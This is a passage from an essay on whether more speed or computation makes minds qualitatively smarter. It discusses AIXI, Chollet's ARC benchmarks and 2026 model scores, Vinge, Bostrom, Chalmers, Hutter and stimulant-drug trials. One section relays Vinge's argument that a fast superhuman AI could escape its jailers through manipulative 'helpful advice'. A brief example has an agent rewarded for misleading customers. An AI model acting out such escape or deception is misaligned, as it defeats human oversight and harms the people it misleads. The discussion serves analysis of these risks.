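The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No real computer could run it. AIXI gets its score through unlimited prediction and search, without any special faculty of insight. This supports the suspicion, raised in the reading group on Bostrom's book, that quality of thought is ultimately a matter of enough computation. It is much weaker evidence of what more computation will do for a real mind, which can search only a tiny part of the possibilities.

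### Creativity, understanding and the choice of goals

Critics often complain that the formula has no term for creativity or understanding. *Can Intelligence Explode?* replies that the definition implicitly captures creativity, generalisation, planning and most other traits of rational intelligence, since an agent without them would fail in many environments. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if understanding improves an agent's performance anywhere, the score already reflects it, and if it makes no measurable difference, they do not need it to build capable machines. Their position is close to Robert Brandom's view that understanding is practical mastery.

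The reply works as a defence of the definition, but it does not help much in judging a particular enhancement. If an agent's total rises, we cannot tell from the total alone whether the agent has learned to join distant ideas or has become slightly better at thousands of simple tasks.

The same reply does not work for the choice of goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent. They had a good reason to set it up this way, because an agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. The agent often has to discover what earns reward, which may be difficult, but it gets no credit for judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. If an environment rewards a sales agent for misleading customers, an agent that refuses will score lower than one that misleads them successfully.

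A designer could add environments that reward honesty or fair compromise, but the designer would then be deciding which outcomes were good, as Thorndike did when he chose the statistics for his index of cities. The way the measure is defined therefore leaves out judgement of ends, the fourth level of gain.

Some critics think this leaves out part of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's book switches between several meanings of "intelligence". Sometimes it means skill at finding means to an end, and sometimes it means everything human minds can do, including questioning one's own aims. According to the post, an agent with the narrower skill might devote itself to making paperclips, but an agent with all human abilities would be very unlikely to. A commenter replied that people with a deep grasp of literature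 and moral philosophy have sometimes had terrible aims. This is a good reason to doubt that reflection guarantees good goals, but it doesn't show that reflecting on goals takes no ability, or that a measure of success at given goals would detect that ability.

### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range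 of new tasks.

He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but its central part is an average, over many tasks, of a ratio:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is what it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, with a generalisation difficulty of 12 units for both. One had 2 units of prior knowledge and 4 of experience, so its ratio is 12 / (2 + 4), or 2. The other had the same prior knowledge but needed 22 units of experience, so its ratio is 12 / (2 + 22), or 0.5.

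Legg and Hutter's definition would give the giant table of prepared answers a high score because the table succeeds, while Chollet's should give it a very low score because that success comes almost entirely from priors. Chollet's definition is more useful for judging an enhancement, because it distinguishes a system that has gained knowledge from one that has become better at gaining it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the amount of new ground a system covers for a given amount of knowledge and experience. This is still a quantity, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes him as rejecting the idea that intelligence is a quantity of performance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats the definition sympathetically but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Like the 2007 formula, Chollet's definition does not depend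 on whether a system sets its own goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes.

To make the idea testable, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on knowledge people have from very early in life, such as the idea of an object, so that a system cannot gain much by having read more.

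### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, acknowledges that even carefully designed sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable as developers gather training data aimed at them. The new version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that give the player no rules or goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

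ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, first tried the games on people. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at a game and the same information as the machines. The foundation kept only games that at least two people had beaten.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

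(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost nothing. Only actions count, so a machine can compute for as long as it likes between moves, as in Legg and Hutter's framework.

At launch, every leading model that the foundation tested scored below 1%. Eight months later, a model had a perfect score.

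| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Differences in memory explain most of the gap between the last two columns. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI produced the 38.3% itself using settings of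 this kind.

Chollet accepted such memory settings as fair if they are available to every user and nobody developed them for the test. He ruled out software built around the benchmark, which can contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. In an earlier result, Claude Opus 4.6 guided by a hand-made program scored 97.1% on a game that the program's designers knew and 0% on one they did not. The general memory settings contain no such knowledge. They are a quantitative enhancement that gives the same model more usable memory, and they allowed it to solve nearly all of the games, many of which it had failed without them. People taking the test also remember their recent thoughts, so the higher scores are probably the fairer comparison with human players.

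### When a test of novelty is solved

The best evidence that the models understood the games comes from how they played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, the model recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had made up. Such a compact model of a game is close to what Queloz and Beckmann mean by understanding.

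That run cost more than $17,000 in computing, while the people in the study earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The model needed less experience of the games than people did, but it could do far more computation between moves.

Part of the rise may come from training on similar games rather than from greater intelligence. The count of actions covers a model's experience during a game, but Chollet's formula also includes what the model learned beforehand. Outsiders don't know how many similar games a developer used in training. If there were thousands, the games in the test were new to the model only in their details.

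The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence for this. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on the ARC games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

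This evidence concerns one model in July, and the later models are much stronger. Training on puzzle games would also do little to explain the AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in the same year. Some of the gain is therefore probably general. But the puzzles test how a system handles novelty only if they are new to it, which is harder to establish once every developer has seen the format, so a perfect score in March would have been better evidence of learning efficiency than the same score in November.

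The games also contain only a limited kind of novelty. ARC Prize describes their mechanics and goals as closed-ended and does not regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. Like Spearman's analogy problems, the games are set problems, although the solver has to discover what the problem is. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test the ability to create new ideas. Its designers will need a way to mark answers they did not think of themselves.

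Inferring the goal of a game is also easier in one respect than working out what a person wants, because winning confirms that the player got it right. Mowshowitz, a commentator drawing partly on other users' mixed reactions, credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and says that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user was asking for. Mowshowitz also quotes a contrary result from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave the model four times the previous best score for alignment on a set of workplace tasks, largely because in healthcare and insurance work it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

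## A thought experiment: the same mind running a million times faster

Neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor the ARC games account for how long a machine thinks before it acts. An older thought experiment changes only the speed of thinking. If a mind that ran a million times faster also came to understand more or judge better, a purely quantitative enhancement would have produced a qualitative one.

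### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the idea to argue that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner with limited access to outside data, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, a few minutes for the jailers, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

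Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be more than that, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running much faster: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

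Vinge also expected a fast mind to wear out. He wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a millionfold speed-up, a few thousand years take little more than a day, although elsewhere in the essay he suggests that such a mind would last a few weeks. There is no evidence either way, because nobody has lived that long.

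The dog is a persuasive example, but human history suggests that the same kind of brain can develop new kinds of thinking if it has more time. Human brains have probably changed very little in the past thousand years, and in that time people invented calculus, the theory of evolution and the programmable computer, which all brought new kinds of thinking. But these inventions also depended on millions of people who taught and corrected one another and checked their ideas against the world. A single mind thinking alone for a thousand years would have none of that help.

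### A thousand years in one working day

The figure of a million has some basis in hardware estimates. According to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A computer that imitated a brain would need many steps to reproduce what one neuron does, so the whole mind would speed up less than its parts.

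Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, he says that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years of uninterrupted thought.

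Everything outside the emulation would seem extremely slow. A cup that falls one metre takes just under half a second to reach the floor, which would feel like five days. If a colleague took one second to answer a question, the wait would feel like eleven and a half days. An overnight culture of bacteria would seem to take about 1,400 years. *Superintelligence 6* reports Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon hold it back. This objection is strong in biology but weak in pure mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

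### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The philosopher David Chalmers separates speed from intelligence at the outset. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a more intelligent successor, which could do the same in turn. Chalmers calls this an intelligence explosion. A speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, requires only faster computers. Suppose machines as intelligent as people take over the design of processors, and each doubling of speed takes them two years by their own clock. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years:

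2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Twenty doublings would make the machines about a million times faster, and the twentieth would come about two minutes before the four years were up. Nobody expects exactly this to happen, because physics limits the speed of any computer and factories take time to build.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, holds that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each occur without the other. He also describes a combined case in which each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After twenty generations, speed has risen about a millionfold and intelligence by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Without the 10% gains, the machines would be a million times faster but no more intelligent.

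This separation is an assumption. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. His paper also provides a way to ask whether one leads to the other. He says that a capacity G strictly tracks a capacity H, within some class of systems, if having more G always brings at least proportionally more H. G loosely tracks H if any level of H, however high, is guaranteed by enough G:

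for every y there is an x such that, if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y

where *a* is any system in the class.

Chalmers uses these definitions to analyse self-improving machines, but they also apply here if G is speed and H is understanding. If speed strictly tracked understanding, a millionfold speed-up would bring a millionfold increase in understanding, which would be extraordinary. It is more plausible that quality is ultimately only speed, which means that speed loosely tracks understanding. This seems false of Vinge's dog, but it could still be true of people or of some machines, because the relation can hold in one class of systems and fail in another. Chalmers suggests that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with wisdom.

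### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* examines what speed does by considering a mind together with its surroundings. There are three cases.

| What runs faster | Information for each decision | Thought given to each observation |
|---|---|---|
| Mind and world together | Same | Same |
| World only | More | Less |
| Mind only | Less | More |

If an entire simulated society speeds up uniformly, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks all keep pace with one another. If they can see outside, the people there appear to slow down but not to become less intelligent. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, responds that a real speed-up would probably be uneven, so the inhabitants would have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with. That would let them detect the change, but it would not improve their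 decisions.

Speeding up only the world has the same effect as slowing down the mind. Hutter gives the example of someone whose colleagues respond very slowly. If they answered sooner, that person would know more at each step and could make better decisions. But if the world keeps speeding up, new facts eventually arrive faster than a mind of limited capacity can think about them.

Vinge and Bostrom considered the case in which only the mind speeds up. Such a mind can think longer about each thing it observes, which Hutter regards as a key aspect of intelligence and expects to improve its decisions. But it also receives less new information per hour of its own thought, and there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed amount of evidence. Given Tycho Brahe's catalogue, a very fast Kepler might have found the laws of planetary motion in a few hours of real time, but he could not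 have discovered the moons of Jupiter from it, because Brahe had no telescope and never recorded them.

Hutter also suggests how outsiders might tell speed from quality. If the fast minds had reached the upper limit of intelligence and people were not far below it, people could follow a recording of what the minds did by playing it in slow motion. A recording of much better thinking might remain incomprehensible at any speed. The test is imperfect, because a thousand years of ordinary human scholarship would also be hard to follow for a viewer who had not studied it. A medieval astronomer would need years of teaching to understand a recording of a modern physics seminar, even though the speakers' brains were no different from his own.

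### Where more computing stops helping

Extra speed helps only if a mind's methods can make use of it. Hutter points to anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever they are stopped and a better one if they run longer. On simple, well-defined problems, usually search or planning, some of them would find the best possible answer given unlimited computation. On more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, their answers stop improving before they reach the best one. A program that predicts house prices from floor area alone will soon find the best formula of that kind, and running it for another million years won't make it take location into account. Hutter's one exception is AIXI, which would not get stuck this way because it already considers every computable explanation.

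Some problems also have a ceiling that no mind can pass. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, no one could outdo a player who followed the best strategy, and thinking a million times faster would only let that player finish games sooner. Chess also has a best strategy, which a player could in principle find by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. There are far too many lines for anyone to do this in practice, so players can keep getting closer to perfect chess without reaching it.

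Whether such progress counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. If perfect play scores 1, a program that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 has gained almost nothing on that scale. Hutter notes that measuring intelligence *I* as 1/(1 − *I*) instead would turn the same improvement into a jump from 100 to 1,000. He finds the first scale more plausible, because a player very slightly below perfection is not infinitely far from it.

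Hutter doubts that people in the real world are already near the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out. "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs", he writes, and dogs have a similar advantage over worms. This is good evidence that speed did not produce the differences between these species, but another kind of quantity could have. The human cortex has many more neurons than a dog's, and Thorndike would have said that the additional connections explained the whole difference in intelligence.

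### A worked example from chess

Chess makes it possible to compare extra speed with a better method. Suppose that a player has 35 legal moves in each position, which is roughly the average, and that a program examines every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth. A move here means one player's turn. One move ahead there are 35 positions to examine, two moves ahead there are 35², or 1,225, and six moves ahead there are 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion. A millionfold speed-up adds *x* moves, where 35^x = 1,000,000:

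x = log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9

A program that could look six moves ahead in the time allowed can now look almost ten moves ahead.

The better method is to skip positions that cannot affect the choice, which programmers call pruning. Suppose the program has established that its first candidate move leads at worst to an even game. It then finds that the opponent could answer its second candidate by taking its queen for nothing. The second candidate is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the other 34 replies and still choose the same move as a complete search would.

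Pruning saves most when the program examines the best moves first. In that ideal case, and ignoring a factor of about two, the number of positions falls from 35^d to 35^(d/2), where *d* is the depth, as if each position had about 5.9 moves (√35) instead of 35. The program can then look twice as far ahead at its original speed.

| Moves ahead in the same time | Original speed | A million times faster |
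|---|---|---|
| Every move examined | 6 | 9.9 |
| Ideal pruning | 12 | 19.8 |

The program would need to run 1.8 billion times faster to look 12 moves ahead without pruning. A program that looks only ten moves ahead without pruning would need a speed-up of 35¹⁰, or nearly three million billion, to match a pruning program that looks 20 moves ahead. Speed can therefore replace the better method in principle, but the required speed-up grows so steeply with depth that no real computer could achieve it at great depths. In Chalmers's terms, speed loosely tracks depth of search, up to the end of the game, but falls far short of tracking it strictly.

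Someone who thinks quality is only speed can answer that pruning also saves time, because it finds the same move in fewer steps. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, and he sees no obvious reason to treat faster software differently from faster hardware. The pruning argument has some force. At a fixed depth, pruning gives the same result sooner, which is the first level of gain. In a fixed time, it gives a better result on a set problem, which is the second level. Neither gain involves a new integration or better judgement of ends.

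But the program that examines every move would never have invented pruning, however fast it ran, because it has no instructions for finding a better way to search. Somebody had to notice that most positions could not affect the choice. Ideal pruning requires the program to examine the best moves first, before the search has shown which moves are best. Real programs have to estimate this, and good estimates depend on knowledge of chess.

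A program that learns could use a millionfold speed-up to play against itself and acquire such knowledge. Extra speed can therefore improve a mind's methods if the mind can examine and change them. People can do this to some extent, but a dog presumably cannot. This difference explains Vinge's example better than the idea that speed never matters, and also explains why human history looks so different from a thousand years of a dog's life.

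### Could dogs run a genius?

The strongest case for speed relies on the fact that a patient person with paper can carry out any computation. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a mailing-list post, extends this to poodles. A trainer teaches twenty of them to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which is enough to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Simulated copies of the dogs then run at enormous speed on a planet-sized computer, following instructions on a virtual tape. The majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock, so one inattentive dog can't spoil the calculation. If the tape contains a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius, the dogs together perform feats of genius.

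A millionfold speed-up would not be nearly enough. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. Suppose the kennel normally completes one instruction a second and, very generously, that each instruction does as much as one of those operations. At a million times its normal speed, the kennel would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to simulate one second of human thought on the lower estimate.

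In *Re: Genius dogs*, Anders Sandberg (1997) replied that speed increases only quantitative intelligence, the number of problems a mind can solve in a given time, and not qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions. He wrote that an uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia, and that the intelligence in Bostrom's kennel does not belong to the dogs. He compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either.

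Sandberg is right about the dogs, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on their being clever. It shows that a very fast system can produce extremely good thinking if someone supplies the program, but leaves open where the program comes from. Bostrom guessed that it could be quite short, perhaps a simple network with a simple learning rule, and he mentioned backpropagation, the method developers now use to train language models. If a few pages of instructions separate an ordinary mind from a superintelligence, the difference in quality is real but may be easy to overcome for anyone who finds those instructions.

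Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, argued that an average person would not come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He proposed testing this by giving an average person hard problems from Mensa tests and unlimited time. The untimed puzzles in Schirner and colleagues' study come close to this test, and low scorers did not make up for their disadvantage by taking longer. But the participants were free to give up, and they had minutes rather than centuries. Albert Einstein needed eight years to complete general relativity and had to learn new mathematics on the way. Finney's claim is plausible for a person who never learns anything new, but much less certain for one who can spend a century studying geometry.

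Brent Allsop (1998) raised a different difficulty in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI*. Bostrom had written in a draft *FAQ* on superintelligence that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Allsop argued that time alone can produce great intelligence from none, since the molecules on the early Earth were less intelligent than a dog, yet eventually produced dogs and people.

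But evolution varied the design in each generation and kept the versions that survived, rather than running one unchanging mind for billions of years. That is closer to Vinge's rewired dog than to his fast one. Vinge also observes that people can model the world in their heads and ask what would happen if they did something, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. In that case a new kind of thinking produced the extra speed, whereas the thought experiment starts with the speed.

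### Understanding, bodies, culture and experience

Other critics deny that faster processing would improve intelligence. Several of them wrote in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's paper. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, set out to provide "reality checks" on his philosophical arguments. According to Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, she denies that the brain is a computer and considers consciousness crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. On her view, making a computer faster would not give it more understanding.

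Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, objected that a brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its surroundings. Awret reports his view that an AI confined to a virtual world would have greatly reduced abilities, because nobody could simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. That dependence on surroundings is also a serious problem for a fast mind in an ordinary body. Raising an arm takes about half a second, which would be nearly six days for a mind running a million times faster than normal. A craftsman who learns by handling materials would gain very little from such a mind.

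The psychiatrist Chris Nunn objects that information is intrinsically contextual, which makes intelligence hard to define. A nod means yes in most countries and no in parts of Bulgaria, and nobody can work out which is meant by thinking about the movement alone. Chalmers describes Nunn's concern as one about culture. People learn most such meanings from others, only as fast as those others speak and act. Judgement about people may depend even more on the pace of others, since a parent or a diplomat often has to wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

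The philosopher David Pearce made a related argument outside the symposium. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) lists six requirements for what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. Five are a unified conscious experience of the world, a self, the ability to take other people's perspectives, a sense of what is important or trivial, and the ability to reason in different states of consciousness, such as dreams. The sixth is the rule-following mathematical and linguistic skill that IQ tests score, and Pearce thinks faster computers clearly accelerate only this one.

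Two of Pearce's requirements are close to wisdom as psychologists study it, and researchers can test a system's perspective-taking or its sense of what is important without settling whether it is conscious. His claim about unified experience is much harder to assess because there is no agreed test for it, so we can't yet use it to identify which improvements in thinking a machine would lack. Greenfield's appeal to consciousness has the same weakness. If an unconscious machine explained unfamiliar cases as well as the best human expert, she would have to say what its understanding lacked in practice.

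### Chalmers's reply

In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers says that his argument never depended on treating intelligence as information processing. The argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence". Evolution produced human understanding, and a sufficiently good emulation of a brain should have it too, so people can probably build machines with human-level understanding. Designers can usually improve on a first version, so they can then build machines with greater understanding, which can in turn design machines with even more. To provide a body and culture, engineers can give an AI a robot body and a community, or simulate both, which takes more computing power.

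The reply works well against the claim that understanding, bodies or culture set a permanent limit at the human level. It is less effective against Greenfield, who rejects its first step. If the brain does something that no computer can do, simulating its computations will leave that out. Chalmers also answers this objection in his original paper, arguing that the machine doesn't have to be a computer. If brains depend on some other physical process, engineers could build devices that use it. A critic who rejects this would have to hold that the process is beyond physics or that people will never reproduce it.

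Substituting a new word can make some premises less plausible. The argument needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

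He also repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. Some teachers teach teachers, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form, but few people would expect the explosion, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Whether understanding behaves more like chip design or more like teaching is a factual question that we can't settle from the form of the argument, though wisdom seems closer to teaching.

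Even if the proportionality thesis is true of understanding, the reply shows only that understanding could be extended, not that speed alone would extend it. Chalmers himself says that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better will not produce more intelligent brains. Faster emulations would contribute indirectly, by researching learning methods or modifying their own brains, and the improvement itself would have to come from some other method.

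Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers could produce something very close to superintelligence. In the reply, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses, and he places it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. In terms of practical power, this is hard to dispute. But the being would have to act as fast as it thinks, since much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. It could also use exactly the same methods as the original physicists and just get the same result sooner. Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to separate here. He suggests distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms and treating the question of which counts as greater intelligence as a matter of definition.

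## Stimulant drugs: more effort and the quality of thinking

Many healthy people take prescription drugs in the hope of thinking better. *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of people had done so in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. Three of the best-studied drugs are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine (the main ingredient of Adderall) and modafinil (sold as Provigil). Doctors prescribe the first two mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day.

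All three drugs affect the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to one another. A cell releases a chemical such as dopamine and then reabsorbs it. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) explains that methylphenidate slows the reabsorption of dopamine and, more weakly, of noradrenaline, so both remain active for longer. Dopamine is involved in motivation and the expectation of reward, and noradrenaline in alertness. Dextroamphetamine has similar effects and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil slows the reabsorption of dopamine too, but it acts on several other chemicals and researchers understand it less well.

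Users generally hope that stimulants will sharpen their attention and so improve their thinking. The drugs might instead make people more alert and more willing to work without changing what they can do, which would be a purely quantitative enhancement.

### Alertness, reward and attention

In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) looked for the drugs' effects in brain scans from an American study of 11,875 children aged 8 to 11. Of these children, 5,795 had complete data, including 337 who had taken a stimulant on the morning of the scan. The researchers compared the resting functional connectivity of these 337 with that of the other children. They then checked the results in five healthy adults, scanning each for about three hours in total, with and without a dose of methylphenidate.

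The largest differences in connectivity were in regions that control movement, where connectivity also changes with how awake a person is, and in networks that help people judge what is rewarding and remember how to get it. The brain's attention networks showed no significant difference, although the sample was large enough to detect quite a small one. The five adults showed the same main changes as the children. The evidence that attention networks stay the same comes mainly from the children, and most of the children taking a stimulant had ADHD.

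Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks, such as maths homework, feel more worthwhile. A child who keeps working instead of looking for something more interesting will seem more attentive, even if the drug has not improved the child's ability to direct attention.

Stimulants also resembled sleep in their effects. The differences in connectivity between children on and off the drugs were similar to those between children who slept more and less. Among children who slept little, those who took stimulants had better school grades than those who didn't, and did about as well as rested children. Among well-rested children without ADHD, those who took a stimulant had no better grades or test scores than those who didn't. They reacted about a tenth of a second faster in a memory task, but reaction time is only weakly related to IQ.

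The children's doctors and parents decided who took the drugs, so other differences between the families could explain some of these results. Grades also reflect months of work, while the researchers recorded whether a child had taken a stimulant on one morning. As Kay and colleagues acknowledge, attention involves more than one brain network. Their study is good evidence that stimulants affect wakefulness and motivation, but scans of resting children reveal little about the quality of their thinking.

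### Forty people and a knapsack

Bowman and colleagues tested the quality of thinking more directly, with a puzzle called the knapsack problem. Each item in a set has a weight and a value, and a person must choose the items that give the greatest total value within a weight limit. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilograms and there are three items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
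| A | 6 | 13 | 2.17 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 2 |

An obvious method, which computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, is to take the item with the most value per kilogram first and carry on down the list. Here that means taking A, which leaves room for only four kilograms, so nothing else fits and the total is 13. The best choice is B and C, with a total of 20, but to find it a person has to give up the item that looks best on its own.

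The researchers measured difficulty by how many items a person must pack correctly before the greedy method will pack the rest correctly. The difficulty here is one, because once B is in the knapsack, A no longer fits and the method goes on to C. The eight problems in the experiment had 10 or 12 items and difficulties from 0 to 4. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations, too many to try in the four minutes allowed.

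Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. They received methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in different orders, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. After 90 minutes they attempted each of the eight problems twice. A screen showed the total weight and value of the items they had chosen, so they did not have to do the sums, but it did not show whether they had found the best answer.

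Participants solved about half of the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change their chance of success. The average value they packed was slightly but significantly lower on the drugs, even though they put in more effort. The first two columns of this table show the increase in effort.

| Drug | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt | Correlation with efficiency on placebo |
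|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 | −0.43 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 | −0.21 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds* | 1.9* | −0.55 |

*Not statistically significant.

A move means putting an item into the knapsack or taking one out. After taking methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo.

Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of this effort by the average value gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. Making more moves explains part of that fall. Someone who reaches a value of 20 in 10 moves gains 2 per move, while someone who reaches it in 16 moves gains only 1.25, even if the extra moves were harmless double-checking. Better evidence is that people's first full knapsacks had fewer items in common with the best solution when they were on the drugs, so they were already choosing less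 well early in the attempt. The researchers conclude that the drugs made people's search more random.

The last column of the table shows the correlation between people's value per move on a drug and their value per move on the placebo. The correlations are negative, so people who were more efficient than average on the placebo tended to be less efficient than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues think the weaker performers gained from trying harder, while the stronger ones became less systematic.

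Luck alone could bring the best performers closer to average on another day, but it would not push them below average. Still, this reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers did not predict it and estimated it from 40 people. It is also odd that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

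Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, had already given the same eight problems to people who had taken no drugs. These participants kept working well after extra effort had stopped improving their results. Those who found the best solution often did so quickly, but did not seem to realise it. People in that position need a better way to search, or a way to tell when they have finished, rather than more persistence. The evidence from the drug trial is that stimulants did not help with either searching or knowing when to stop.

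### An exam with facts and inferences

Many students take stimulants for exams. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 healthy students 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Viking settlements and the effects of alcohol on sleep. The students took an exam the next day. One group received methylphenidate before studying, another received it before the exam, and a third received a placebo both times.

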